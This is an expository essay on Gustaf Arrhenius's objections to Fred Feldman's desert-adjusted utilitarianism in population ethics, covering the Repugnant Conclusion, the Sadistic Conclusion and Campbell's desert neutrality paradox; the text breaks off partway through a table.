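# Gustaf Arrhenius on desert-adjusted utilitarianism and population ethics

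## Feldman's theory and the problem it was meant to solve

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Philosophers in the field look for a population axiology, a theory that ranks such populations by how good they are, even when people's welfare also differs. In the 1990s Fred Feldman, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proposed an axiology in which the value of a life depends on both how much welfare the person gets and how much they deserve. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius first criticized the proposal and later reworked the part he thought worth keeping.

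Arrhenius is best known for impossibility theorems, which prove that no population axiology can meet a short list of conditions that all look hard to give up. Arrhenius (2011) is a late example. He took up desert in chapter 9 of his Uppsala dissertation, *Future Generations* (2000), just before the chapter in which he proves four such theorems. In a later journal article, *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics* (2003), he concludes that Feldman's theory is not convincing as a population axiology. In two further papers, *Desert as Fit* (2006) and *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice* (2007), he mostly leaves population aside and asks whether one of Feldman's ideas, stated as axioms, gives a decent theory of distributive justice.

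### Total utilitarianism and two objections to it

According to total utilitarianism, an action is right when no alternative would produce a larger sum of welfare, and wrong otherwise. The theory ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, with larger sums being better.

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, regardless of who gets it. Arrhenius illustrates this with five apples that stand for units of welfare. Giving two to Wlodek and three to Ewa is exactly as good as giving three to Wlodek and two to Ewa, or all five to Wlodek. Worse, if an unequal distribution would raise the total even slightly, total utilitarians have a duty to bring it about. In *Taking Justice Too Seriously* (1995), Peter Vallentyne makes the complaint with a harsher case: utilitarianism requires torturing or killing an innocent person whenever others gain more happiness than the victim loses.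 Utilitarians can count the riots that follow when people believe an injustice has happened, but they give no weight to the injustice itself.

Philosophers call this the objection from justice, and Feldman (1997) calls it the most profound moral objection to act utilitarianism in *Adjusting utility for justice*. In his example, the Haves have enjoyed large amounts of pleasure all their lives, with goods they stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots have struggled and suffered without any pleasure, and they are decent to everybody, including the Haves. Some extra goods become available, and they will produce the same amount of pleasure whichever group receives them. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between the two groups, but almost anyone else would give the goods to the Have Nots.

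The other objection concerns numbers of people. Suppose one population has ten people with 100 units of welfare each, for a total of 1,000, and another has 1,001 people with one unit each, so that their lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism ranks the second population as better because its total is 1,001. However large and happy the first population is, a large enough population at one unit each will have a higher total. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), named this result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with very high welfare, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living is better, other things being equal. The other-things-equal clause requires that the compared populations do not differ in any value apart from welfare. The clause makes no difference if only welfare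 has value, but its interpretation matters a good deal once desert has value too.

Feldman (1997), introducing the reprint of *Justice, desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, traces the problem to what he calls totalism, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the values its inhabitants receive. He finds the view attractive because it is hard to see what else a world's value could be. But if there are enough recipients, the sum can be huge even though each person's share is tiny.

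### Justicism

Feldman's remedy, which he calls justicism, is a desert-adjusted version of total utilitarianism. It still relies on a sum but changes what is added up. He developed it from some suggestions by the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano to meet the objection from justice, and only afterwards noticed a use for it in population ethics. In *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Feldman (1995) describes its answer to the question of how many people there should be as "a sort of happy by-product".

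The theory starts with episodes of pleasure or pain. An episode's intrinsic value depends only on how much pleasure or pain the recipient gets in it and how much the recipient deserves in it. The value of a life is the sum of the values of its episodes, and the value of a population is the sum of the values of its lives. Feldman writes in terms of pleasure mostly for ease of teaching; any other measure of welfare would work as well. Here (p, d) denotes a life with p units of welfare led by a person who deserves d units, and IV(p, d) denotes the intrinsic value of that life, meaning what it adds to the value of a population once desert is taken into account.

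The amount d is the person's desert level. It may be positive, negative (the person deserves pain) or zero (neutral desert). It depends on how much pleasure or pain the person has already had, their moral worthiness, their rights and legitimate claims, and their past conscientious effort. In a simplified scoring game that Feldman sketches in a footnote, a deserving player who receives n units of pleasure then deserves n fewer, and the player who gave them gains n/2 units of desert. Feldman also holds that people start out equal, each deserving some modest amount of happiness merely for being a person. He sets this amount at 100.

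This is a broad notion of desert. Many philosophers think that people can deserve things only on the basis of what they are responsible for, but Feldman thinks that someone who falls ill through bad luck can deserve an expensive treatment. Belardinelli (2020), in *Comparative and non-comparative aspects of desert-adjusted axiologies*, points out that Feldman needs this breadth. If desert is the only correction to welfare, it has to account for everything that can make a distribution unjust. Relying on desert in this way raises a difficulty, because showing that one person is more deserving than another does not establish how many units of welfare either deserves. Arrhenius knows of no defender of such theories who has shown how to derive these amounts from comparisons of desert.

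Under Feldman's six principles, positive desert enhances the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain, negative desert mitigates both, and neutral desert changes neither. This gives him the result he wants in the case of the Haves and the Have Nots. The Have Nots have had too little, have behaved well and have a rightful claim to the goods, so a unit of pleasure is worth more when it goes to them.

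Mitigation can go past zero, so that desert makes a pleasure bad or a pain good. Feldman calls this transvaluation, but he is not firm about how often it happens. For a person who deserves ten units of pain, he draws two possible curves for the value of pleasure, which Belardinelli sets side by side. The pleasure has no value on one curve and negative value on the other. Feldman also wavers over whether deserved pain has a small positive value or none.

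Feldman gives no general formula for IV, and he calls his choice of numbers "somewhat arbitrary". What exists is a handful of values. In the table below, the last column holds the desert value of each life, DV(p, d), which is the part of its intrinsic value that comes from desert: IV minus p. (The 2007 paper calls it "fit value".)

| Life (p, d) | The person | IV(p, d) | DV(p, d) |
|---|---|---|---|
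| (100, 100) | deserves 100 and gets it | 200 | 100 |
| (1, 100) | deserves 100, gets 1 | −49 | −50 |
| (0, 100) | deserves 100, gets nothing | −50 | −50 |
| (1, 1) | deserves 1 and gets it | 2 | 1 |
| (−10, −10) | deserves 10 units of pain and gets them | +2.5 | 12.5 |

The value for (1, 1) is a safe inference from Feldman's example of a billion billion people who each deserve and receive one unit. He puts the value of their world at two billion billion, or two per person.

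Feldman gives only a few points on the curve for desert level 100, and readers of his graph disagree about the value of (50, 100). Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, reads it as about 60 and reports that Vallentyne reads it as 75. A straight line from −50 to 200 would give Vallentyne's 75, but it would also put (1, 100) at −47.5. Feldman's value of −49 lies below that line, which favors Carlson's reading, though the numbers may be too imprecise to support either.

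The second row matters most for population ethics. If a life at (1, 100) has negative value, then a vast population of such lives has vast negative value. Feldman hopes to escape the Repugnant Conclusion in this way.

### The merit-idea and the fit-idea

The second row contradicts the first of the six principles, that positive desert enhances the goodness of pleasure. A person with neutral desert who gets one unit of pleasure has a life worth 1, since neutral desert doesn't change the value of pleasure. The same unit should be worth more than 1 to the world when it goes to somebody who deserves 100, but Feldman puts it at −49.

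In 1997, Erik Carlson pointed out the clash and suggested that Feldman's real view must be narrower, with positive desert enhancing a pleasure when the amount received is roughly the amount deserved. In *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, Ingmar Persson (1997) argued that Feldman moves between two different thoughts in the theory, a diagnosis Arrhenius adopted.

The merit-idea is that the more a person deserves, the more valuable that person's pleasure is. Arrhenius writes it as a condition on IV. If p > 0 and d₁ > d₂ ≥ 0, then IV(p, d₁) > IV(p, d₂). This means that if two lives contain the same amount of pleasure, the life of the more deserving person is more valuable. The six principles mostly express this idea. The fit-idea is that the closer a person's welfare is to what the person deserves, the better. It is behind the −49, because someone who deserves 100 and gets 1 gets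 far less than they deserve.

Feldman's own numbers show the conflict, even without the principles. On the merit-idea, (1, 100) must be worth more than (1, 1), since the pleasure is the same and the desert is greater. But in the table, (1, 100) is worth −49 and (1, 1) is worth 2.

A similar clash arises with very large amounts of pleasure. Feldman considers a world with a single inhabitant who enjoys slightly more than a billion billion units of pleasure, and he wants to deny that this world is supremely good. He argues that pleasure beyond what a person deserves has decreasing marginal value for the world, and suggests that this world's total value might be around 1,000. With neutral desert, the same pleasure would be worth its full billion billion, so here too positive desert has made pleasure less valuable.

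Carlson says Persson convinced him that the fit-idea is more reasonable than the merit-idea, and Feldman's broad notion of desert gives defenders of justicism a good argument for the same choice. Belardinelli observes that if need is a ground of desert, the merit-idea implies that a life becomes more valuable as the person's needs increase. Suppose a woman has ten units of pleasure. The merit-idea implies that her life would be better if she had the same ten units and a painful disease that entitled her to more, which is hard to believe. The fit-idea avoids this result whenever people have less than they deserve, because a greater claim then means a worse fit.

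Still, the numbers do not depend on fit alone. Both (100, 100) and (1, 1) are perfect fits, yet the desert value of the first is 100 and that of the second is 1, so how much a person deserves matters even when everyone gets exactly what they deserve. Persson allowed for a third reading that combines fit and merit, and these two values suit it better than a reading based on either one alone. He rejected all three readings, partly because each applies to one person at a time, while justice also concerns how people fare compared with one another.

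Arrhenius set out to repair the principles so that they would match what Feldman does in population ethics. His repair depends on a distinction that the original six lack. Pleasure is deserved, in his usage, if it roughly matches the person's desert level. Otherwise it is more than deserved or less than deserved. (How rough a match may be, he does not specify.)

If someone has positive desert, say at level 100, and gets about 100 units of pleasure, her desert makes the pleasure better. If she gets far more, her desert makes the pleasure less good but never bad, which is how Arrhenius interprets the talk of decreasing marginal value. If she gets far less, her desert makes the pleasure less good and may make it bad, as it does at (1, 100). If she gets pain, her desert makes the pain worse. For someone with negative desert, pleasure is less good than it would otherwise be and may be bad, while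 pain is less bad and may be good.

In his dissertation, Arrhenius keeps Feldman's rule that neutral desert changes nothing, though he concedes in a footnote that this does not fully capture the fit-idea. If a person deserves nothing and receives ten units of pleasure, what they receive does not fit what they deserve. Arrhenius reports that by the time of the journal article, Feldman had told him in personal communication that his original principles on neutral desert were confused, and had accepted the article's version.

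A similar problem arises with pain. Suppose a man deserves ten units of pain and suffers a thousand. Because his desert is negative, the principle as it stands implies that his pain is less bad than it would be if his desert were neutral, even though nearly all of it exceeds what he deserved. Arrhenius finds this odd from the standpoint of proportional punishment and recommends restricting the principle to deserved pain. When he summarizes his proposal in 2006, he says that negative desert makes pain worse if the pain is a poor fit with what the person deserves.

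By then Arrhenius had also come to doubt the terms "enhancing" and "mitigating". To say that desert enhances the value of a pleasure, one must say what that value is being compared with. The merit-idea gives a clear answer, because more desert always makes a given pleasure more valuable. On the fit-idea, more desert can raise or lower the value. If a person has one unit of pleasure, raising their desert from 1 to 100 lowers the value of their life from 2 to −49. If they have 100 units, the same increase matches what they deserve to what they receive and should make their life better. Arrhenius therefore dropped both terms and stated the fit-idea directly, as a set of conditions on desert value.

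## Few people with excellent lives or very many with barely good ones

Feldman's solution to the Repugnant Conclusion depends on the value of −49 for a life at (1, 100), in which a person gets one unit but deserves the 100 due to every person. Parfit's original example starts with ten billion people who have a very high quality of life. If each deserves 100 units and gets them, each life is worth 200, for a total of two trillion. A billion billion lives at (1, 100) have a total value of −49 billion billion, and adding more lowers the total further, so no number of such lives can be better than the original ten billion.

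In a note to *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Feldman argues that even if these lives make the world worse, killing the people who lead them would make it worse still. These people already exist, and they would then get even less of what they deserve. On his numbers, the value of each life would fall from −49 for (1, 100) to −50 for (0, 100), so the negative value is a reason not to bring such people into existence but not a reason to end their lives.

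In *Future Generations* (2000), Arrhenius describes the starting amount of 100 as a reversal of the Christian doctrine of original sin. He finds the thought behind it compelling and expects that many people share it. He also thinks it could explain the critical level in the theory of the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, which he examines in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). In critical-level utilitarianism, a life with welfare u contributes u − k, where k is positive, so a life with welfare between zero and k is good for the person who lives it but makes the world worse.

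Critical-level utilitarians need to explain how adding a life worth living can make an outcome worse. Feldman's answer is that the person deserved more. He names no critical level, but the values he assigns imply one. For people who deserve 100 units of welfare, the value of a life must cross zero somewhere between one unit received and 100. If the value rose in a straight line from −50 at zero units to 200 at 100 units, it would cross zero at 20.

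### When are two populations equal in desert?

Arrhenius accepts the arithmetic. His main objection concerns the other-things-equal clause in the Repugnant Conclusion. To apply this clause to a theory that counts desert, one has to know when two populations are equal in desert. Feldman assumes that they are equal when the people in them have the same desert level, which Arrhenius calls the Same Merit Interpretation. Arrhenius proposes the Same Desert Value Interpretation, on which they are equal when their total desert value is the same.

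In Feldman's comparison everyone deserves 100, so the comparison meets the clause on the Same Merit Interpretation. But each happy person has a desert value of +100, and each person in the larger population has −50. On Arrhenius's interpretation, Feldman is comparing an extremely just world with an extremely unjust one, and his preference for the just one does not show that justicism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

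Arrhenius argues from the purpose of the "other things being equal" clause. Somebody might prefer a crowded population to a happy one because the crowded one contains a vast number of different cultures, while the people in the happy one all live very similar lives. That preference would not seem so repugnant, and the clause is there to exclude such cases. The other things must therefore be equal in value, and two populations whose members deserve the same can still differ enormously in how good they are with regard to desert.

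Arrhenius gives an example in which the Same Merit Interpretation fails badly. Suppose everyone in both populations is a terrible sinner who deserves eternal torment. Someone who cares about desert may well prefer the crowded population, because it is better for sinders to have very low welfare than very high welfare. The desert levels are the same, so on the Same Merit Interpretation this person has accepted an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion. But the preference comes entirely from desert, and the clause should exclude that influence. This seems to be a good reason to give up the Same Merit Interpretation, at least for a theory that values fit. Feldman also needs the idea of fit to get −49, so it is odd for him to ignore fit when he applies the clause.

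One could object that justicism has no separate desert value to hold equal. As Arrhenius reported in 2006, Feldman's considered view is that the basic bearer of value is a whole state of affairs in which a person gets a certain amount of pleasure and deserves a certain amount. Arrhenius does not think much depends on this, because desert value is intrinsic value minus welfare and can be calculated either way.

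### A crowd with the same desert value

On the Same Desert Value Interpretation, Arrhenius constructs the crowded population to match the total desert value, x, of any happy population whose members get what they deserve. A life at (1, 1) has a desert value of 1, so x such lives have the same total. If their total welfare doesn't exceed the first population's, he adds people with neutral desert and one unit of welfare each until it does. In Feldman's original theory, neutral desert changes nothing, so these people raise total welfare without affecting total desert value.

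With a thousand happy people, the numbers are as follows.

| Population | Welfare | Desert value | Intrinsic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives at (100, 100) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 lives at (1, 1) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 lives at (1, 1) and one at (1, 0) | 100,001 | 100,000 | 200,001 |

The first two populations are equally good. Adding one more barely happy person to the larger one makes it better, even though nobody in it has more than one unit of welfare.

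The weak point is the life at (1, 0), which should have a slightly negative desert value according to the fit-idea. The larger population would then have less desert value than the happy one, so the comparison would no longer satisfy the clause.

Arrhenius addresses this in a note to the 2003 article. If desert value varies continuously, some life will have a desert value of exactly zero. At one unit of welfare, desert value is +1 for a person who deserves 1 and −50 for a person who deserves 100, so it must be zero for someone who deserves an amount in between. He adds that even if no single life had a desert value of zero, one could assemble a group whose positive and negative values cancel out.

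Feldman's own numbers provide such a group. Fifty lives at (1, 1) have a desert value of +50, and one life at (1, 100) has −50. Together they add 51 units of welfare and no net desert value. Adding them to the 100,000 people at (1, 1) gives a population with 100,051 units of welfare, the same desert value as before, and an intrinsic value of 200,051. The argument therefore works without the life at (1, 0).

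Arrhenius qualifies his claim because the Repugnant Conclusion is about any population with very high welfare, including people who get much more or much less than they deserve, and Feldman gives no formula for these people's desert value. In the dissertation, Arrhenius writes that justicism "in all likelihood" has the repugnant implication. In the abstract of the article, he claims only that it is not clear whether justicism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

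The stronger wording seems defensible if lives at (1, 1) and (1, 100) are both possible. With desert values of +1 and −50 to combine, one can build a crowd with any whole-number total, then enlarge it in groups of 51 until its welfare is high enough. It doesn't matter how Feldman would value the happy lives, as long as their total desert value is finite. (Fractions are no great obstacle, since the clause only asks for rough equality.)

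Feldman could reject the comparison of totals and require the same average desert value instead. The average is 100 among the happy people and 1 among the people at (1, 1), so the larger population would not meet the clause. But justicism adds up value rather than averaging it, so changing the clause would change only what we call the ranking. Justicism would still rank 100,001 people at (1, 1) above 1,000 people at (100, 100), by 200,002 to 200,000, although everybody in both populations gets exactly what they deserve.

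### What happens if everyone deserves the same

Feldman also runs into trouble on the Same Merit Interpretation. If everyone in both populations has neutral desert, justicism on his original principles ranks the populations exactly as total utilitarianism does. A population of 100,001 people at (1, 0) is then better than one of a thousand people at (100, 0), because its total value is 100,001 rather than 100,000. Arrhenius calls this a conclusion analogous to the Repugnant Conclusion. Feldman can still deny the general claim, because it fails when everyone deserves 100, but he must accept it for people who deserve nothing.

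Arrhenius notes that the fit-idea does not help here either. If people with neutral desert get more than they deserve, the very happy ones exceed their desert by 100 units and the barely happy ones by only one. Suppose the misfit reduces the value of (100, 0) to 60 and the value of (1, 0) to 0.9. Then 67 barely happy people outweigh one very happy person, whereas it took 101 before. Feldman could avoid this conclusion only if one unit of pleasure for somebody who deserves nothing were worth zero or less, which is hard to believe.

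A desert level of 1 gives the same result without any assumption about neutral desert. Each life at (1, 1) is worth 2. A thousand people at (100, 1) have a finite total value, so enough lives worth 2 will add up to more.

### Feldman's replies

Under justicism, Feldman's world of a billion billion people at (1, 1) is a million times as valuable as a world of ten billion people at (100, 100). Feldman offers two replies, which Arrhenius answers in the dissertation.

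One of Feldman's suggestions is that this world may not be repugnant. The people in it deserve far less than we do, and they all get exactly what they deserve. The total amount of good they enjoy is also enormous. Since everything is as it ought to be, Feldman doubts that we should find this world horrible.

Arrhenius answers that the repugnance is comparative. Most philosophers in the field reject the Repugnant Conclusion without thinking that a world of lives barely worth living is bad in itself. They cannot accept that such a world is better than one full of excellent lives. He makes the same point against Torbjörn Tännsjö, Richard Hare and Jesper Ryberg, who suggest that the conclusion is easier to accept if ordinary privileged lives are themselves barely worth living. Even if they are right about our lives, a future with the same number of people as now, all very well off, would obviously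 be better than one with vastly more people at our level.

This seems a good answer to Feldman. Everyone in the happy world also gets what they deserve, so the justice of the crowded world cannot explain why the crowded world should be better. Justicism ranks the crowded world higher because of its size.

Arrhenius also argues that desert makes the conclusion worse. People with a high desert level are morally worthier or have made greater efforts than people with a low one, so it is hard to see how their desert could count in favor of the crowd. The difference need not be one of worth or effort, since on Feldman's broad notion of desert, people may deserve less simply because they have fewer needs or weaker claims. But that is no reason to prefer the crowd either.

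Feldman also replies that the description of the crowded world may be incoherent. If everyone deserves 100 merely for being a person, people who deserve only 1 must have done something wrong. Their evil deeds would make the world worse, but the calculation leaves out those deeds.

According to Arrhenius, the calculation already includes them. He imagines the happy population as people who help each other. Their desert is high because of their characters, and their welfare is high because they cooperate. The others live in something like Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, a war of everyone against everyone. Their desert is low because they have mean characters, and their welfare is low because they fail to cooperate.

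He is right that justicism cannot include a further penalty, because the values it sums depend only on welfare and desert. If evil deeds made the world worse in some other way, Feldman's theory would be incomplete.

Feldman develops his worry further in the long note that contains his scoring game, where he considers how people who start out deserving 100 could come to deserve only 1. Suppose that each of ten players inflicts 198 units of pain on a deserving person. Under the game's rules, each player loses 99 units of desert, and the world's value falls by twice the amount of pain. The total loss is 3,960 (Feldman prints 5,960), or 396 per player. Giving each player one deserved unit of pleasure afterwards adds back only 2 per player. With more players, the world would be even worse.

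Feldman overlooks half of his rule here. A deserving person who suffers 198 units of pain also gains 198 units of desert. If all ten players both inflict and suffer that much, they end up deserving 199 each. The mistake doesn't hurt his case, because correcting it makes a world of people who deserve 1 even harder to reach through cruelty.

People can also lower their desert level by enjoying 99 units of deserved pleasure. But if they then get one more, they have had 100 units in total. Their lives are clearly more than barely worth living, and Feldman readily calls their world extraordinarily good.

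The game has no rule for people who merely fail to help one another, as in Arrhenius's Hobbesian world. Since moral worthiness and past effort affect desert, selfish and idle people could deserve much less than 100 without torturing anybody. Without a way to convert such facts into units, we cannot say whether they could deserve as little as 1. If they deserved 100 in their early years and got almost nothing, those episodes would also count heavily against their world, since justicism adds up a life episode by episode. The pair (1, 1) does not record this history.

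Feldman's success in avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion therefore depends largely on whether people can deserve very little without something terrible having happened first. If everyone in every possible population deserved about 100, every life at one unit would have a desert value of around −50. No number of such people could match the happy population in desert value, and Feldman would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion on either interpretation. But 100 is a stipulated starting point, and his theory allows desert levels to change. He himself assigns a value to the world of people at (1, 1). An axiology should be able to rank all possible populations, including populations of people unlike us.

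Some later work on desert casts doubt on the fixed starting amount. Rendall, in *Priority and Desert* (2013), defends a form of desert-adjusted utilitarianism on which all desert claims in distributive justice are comparative, so that the worse off have stronger claims than the better off. If all desert is comparative, it is hard to see what would produce the −49 in a world where everyone has one unit, since nobody there has a stronger claim than anyone else.

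### The clause in the impossibility theorems

Arrhenius's impossibility theorems use the same clause. The conditions in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) all end with "other things being equal". The Egalitarian Dominance Condition, for example, concerns two populations of the same size. If everyone in the first has the same welfare, and it is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better, other things being equal.

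Someone who values desert might reject this condition because it may be better if sinners all have less welfare. That would be a counterexample on the Same Merit Interpretation, but not on the Same Desert Value Interpretation, because the two populations differ in desert value. If their desert value is equal, someone who adds desert value to welfare has no reason to deny that the better-off population is better.

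The theorems therefore apply to more than utilitarianism. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016) explains that the "other things being equal" clause is needed because populations also differ in facts other than welfare that may matter to their value. In *Précis Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2017) argues that the theorems are a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, since one can assume that other values do not decide between the populations. Applying this to desert requires populations with the right welfare levels and equal desert value, which Arrhenius tries to construct in his argument against Feldman. The précis summarizes a monograph that Academia Europaea's *Gustaf Arrhenius* lists as forthcoming in 2014, but the book does not seem to have come out.

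Philosophers do dispute the theorems on grounds unrelated to desert. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* discusses the assumption that a finite series of slight differences connects any two welfare levels. Without this assumption, a theory can satisfy all the conditions by ranking some welfare levels so far above others that no number of lives at the lower level can make up the difference.

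## Adding people who suffer

On Feldman's numbers, someone at (−10, −10), who deserves ten units of pain and gets them, has a life that is bad for them but worth +2.5 to the world. Four hundred such people are worth +1,000, which has the strange consequence that we could greatly improve the world by creating wicked people and making them suffer.

Enough of these people have a greater total value than a population with excellent lives. A thousand people at (100, 100) have a total value of 200,000, while 80,001 people at (−10, −10) have a total value of 200,002.5. On these numbers, a world in which everyone is wicked and in pain is better than one in which everyone is happy and deserves to be.

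Arrhenius objects that justicism violates what he calls the Negative Mere Addition Principle, according to which adding people with negative welfare makes a population worse, other things being equal. The violation is clear on the Same Merit Interpretation of "other things being equal". If everybody in the original population deserves ten units of pain, adding people who deserve and receive ten units of pain (−10, −10) leaves the desert level unchanged and, according to justicism, makes the population better.

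### What retributivists believe about punishment

Feldman defends the positive value as an expression of the retributivist intuition that it is sometimes good to punish bad people. Arrhenius thinks it distorts that intuition. Retributivists believe that a punished crime is better than an unpunished one, not that it is good for people to commit crimes and suffer for them.

Ranking punishment above impunity does not settle how either compares with the criminal never having existed. Suppose one retributivist values a punished life at +2.5 and an unpunished one at −12.5, while another values them at −5 and −20. (Apart from Feldman's +2.5, these numbers are invented.) Both think punishment adds 15 units of value, but only the first has a reason to create criminals who will be punished.

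Some retributivists do call deserved suffering good. In *Desert*, Hurka (2014) holds that when a vicious person suffers, it is a "desert-good" that two evils, the vice and the pain, occur in the same life. He also thinks that leaving vice unpunished is positively evil. But because the desert-good comes on top of two evils, someone who accepts it can still deny that the whole is good. Feldman's desert value of 12.5 only has to outweigh ten units of pain. If the person's vice also counted as an evil of more than 2.5 units, the total would be negative, but justicism does not allow such a penalty.

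### Ten tortured people or 101 mildly happy ones

In the other case, everyone deserves 100 units of welfare, and we can add either people who suffer terrible pain or people who enjoy one unit of pleasure each. Each mildly happy life is worth −49. Feldman gives no value for a life of terrible pain, but Arrhenius infers in a note to the 2003 article that it must be below −50, the value of getting nothing, because positive desert makes pain worse.

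If a tortured life has a value of −k, then n tortured people are worth −kn, and m mildly happy people are worth −49m. Adding the tortured people is better whenever m is greater than kn/49.

If k = 490, for example, ten tortured lives are worth −4,900, and kn/49 is 100. Adding 101 mildly happy people contributes −4,949, so justicism favors adding the ten tortured people instead. A larger k would only raise the number of mildly happy people required. If a tortured life were worth −49 million, adding ten tortured people would be better than adding a little over ten million mildly happy people.

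This violates Arrhenius's Non-Sadism Condition, under which adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding any number with negative welfare, other things being equal. He calls the opposite view, that adding people with negative welfare can be better, the Sadistic Conclusion.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. In one of Arrhenius's examples, a population consists of one person with 11 units of welfare. Adding nine people with one unit each lowers the average to 2, whereas adding one person at −3 lowers it only to 4. The added happy people count against the outcome because the existing person is so well off. Under justicism, the existing population is irrelevant because each mildly happy life has negative value wherever it occurs.

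That negative value also lets Feldman resist the Repugnant Conclusion, and changing the numbers does not remove the conflict. Suppose everyone deserves 100 units of welfare and, up to that amount, more welfare always makes a life more valuable. If some lives with positive welfare have negative value, enough of them will be worse than any given number of tortured lives. If none do, every life with positive welfare has positive value, and enough people with one unit each will be better than any happy population. As long as the theory adds up the values of lives, it must accept one of these results.

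Erik Carlson doubts that the Sadistic Conclusion is always so bad. He compares two ways of enlarging a population of very happy people. One adds an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, and the other adds one person whose welfare is just below zero. Carlson finds it reasonable to prefer the second, because almost everyone is then very happy and nobody is very unhappy. Arrhenius suspects that this preference comes from thinking that lives barely worth living are bad for the people who live them, which they are not. Still, he concedes that there may be reasons to resist the condition against the Sadistic Conclusion in particular cases, and formulates a weaker one. It requires only that some number of lives at some negative level of welfare are never a better addition than people with positive welfare.

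Justicism also fails this weaker condition if everyone deserves 100 and every life has a finite value. No matter how terrible the pain is or how many people suffer it, a large enough group of mildly happy people will have a lower total value. Carlson's example doesn't support this result, because his unhappy person is barely below zero.

Arrhenius finds the ranking perplexing from the perspective of desert, because if everybody deserves to be happy, it must be better to add people who are somewhat happy than people in agony. Someone who cares about desert might defend the ranking on the grounds that only ten people get far less than they deserve in one case, compared with 101 in the other. But each of the ten is even further from what they deserve, and their lives are bad for them, while the 101 have good lives.

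### Two possible escapes

Feldman could respond by setting the value of a life of deserved pain at zero rather than +2.5. Creating wicked people and punishing them would then not improve the world. Arrhenius replies that this still misrepresents retributivists, who think a punished crime is worse than neutral. The change also still violates the Negative Mere Addition Principle, which requires that adding people with negative welfare make things worse. And it does not affect the choice between the tortured and the mildly happy, because everyone in that example has positive desert.

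The other way to avoid this result is to adopt the Same Desert Value Interpretation. Welfare then determines the ranking, so adding people with positive welfare is always better than adding people with negative welfare, and the theory satisfies both of Arrhenius's conditions.

In the example, the 101 mildly happy people have a desert value of −50 each, or −5,050 in total. Each of the ten tortured people has an intrinsic value of −490, so if each suffers 100 units of pain, their desert value is −390 each, or −3,900 in total. Since the totals differ, other things are not equal, and the case no longer violates the Non-Sadism Condition. But justicism still ranks adding the ten tortured people above adding the 101 others, and this interpretation is the one that undermines Feldman's answer to the Repugnant Conclusion.

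### The desert neutrality paradox

Two decades later, Tim Campbell of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm turned the worry about punished wrongdoers into a paradox for retributivism in general. *Axiological Retributivism and the Desert Neutrality Paradox* (Campbell 2022) defines axiological retributivism as the view that people can deserve what is bad for them, and that an outcome can have positive intrinsic value because they get it. Campbell illustrates the view's appeal with a thought experiment by the American philosopher Larry Temkin. Temkin imagines that Hitler, who feels no remorse, catches a cold while enjoying a blissful afterlife, and he reacts with "Hooray for the cold!"

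Hitler already exists in this example, but Campbell asks what retributivists should say when Hitler exists in one outcome and not in another. Campbell considers only how good the outcomes are with respect to desert, leaving out the badness of the pain itself. On the usual view, Hitler's desert value is highest, and positive, when he suffers exactly as much as he deserves. It falls as he suffers less, reaches zero at some neutral level, and becomes negative if he suffers even less.

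The paradox comes from comparing three outcomes. In A, Hitler does not exist. In A+, he exists at the neutral level, suffering a good deal but less than he deserves. In A++, he suffers exactly what he deserves. The outcomes are otherwise equally good. We are to imagine that A contains other crimes just as bad as Hitler's, so that his crimes don't decide the comparison.

If desert value simply adds up, A++ is better than A, so it is better for Hitler to exist and suffer than never to exist. Campbell finds this very hard to believe, even when he tries to think like a retributivist, and credits Arrhenius with a similar intuition. But retributivists have no reason to say that A++ is worse than A either, since Hitler gets exactly what he deserves. It seems that his existence in A++ should be neutral. If "neutral" means that the outcomes are equally good, the following claims conflict:

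1. A+ is equally as good as A, because Hitler's desert value in A+ is zero.
2. A++ is equally as good as A, because adding an evil person who gets what he deserves is neutral.
3. A+ is therefore equally as good as A++.
4. But A++ is better than A+, because Hitler is closer to what he deserves.

The structure comes from John Broome's work in population ethics. Many people feel that adding a happy person to the world is neutral across a range of welfare levels. But if adding Alice is neutral at two different levels, the two outcomes with Alice must be equally good, even though she is better off in one of them.

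The easiest way to restore consistency is to deny the second claim and accept that A++ is better than A. Feldman's numbers imply this, so justicism is consistent here. Campbell offers another case against this answer, in which a machine can make a perfect replica of Hitler late in life, just as evil as the original and wholeheartedly in favor of his crimes. Campbell asks whether making the replica and then punishing it would improve the world in any respect.

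Campbell thinks not. Retributivists who believe that people deserve punishment only for what they have done could agree with him, because the replica has committed none of the crimes. He replies that being so evil may warrant some punishment by itself, and he later changes the case so that the replica does commit some of the crimes. In this version, we compensate for the harm by making other innocent people better off, and then punish the replica. If everything else balances out, the replica's deserved suffering makes creating it the better option, and a consequentialist may have to say that we are morally required to create and punish it.

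### Can adding a punished person be neutral?

Retributivists who want to keep the second claim can try a different account of neutrality, on which outcomes with and without Hitler are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. We might say the same of Mozart and Debussy as composers. Because incommensurateness is not transitive, A+ and A++ can both be incommensurate with A even though A++ is better than A+, which removes the contradiction.

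Campbell raises two objections, both adapted from Broome. The first is that the proposal is ad hoc. In familiar cases of incommensurateness, each alternative is better in some respect and we cannot weigh those respects precisely, but nothing like this seems true of adding Hitler. The second objection, which seems stronger, uses four outcomes that also involve Stalin.

| Outcome | Stalin | Hitler |
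|---|---|---|
| B | suffers exactly what he deserves | does not exist |
| C | suffers exactly what he deserves | suffers at the neutral level |
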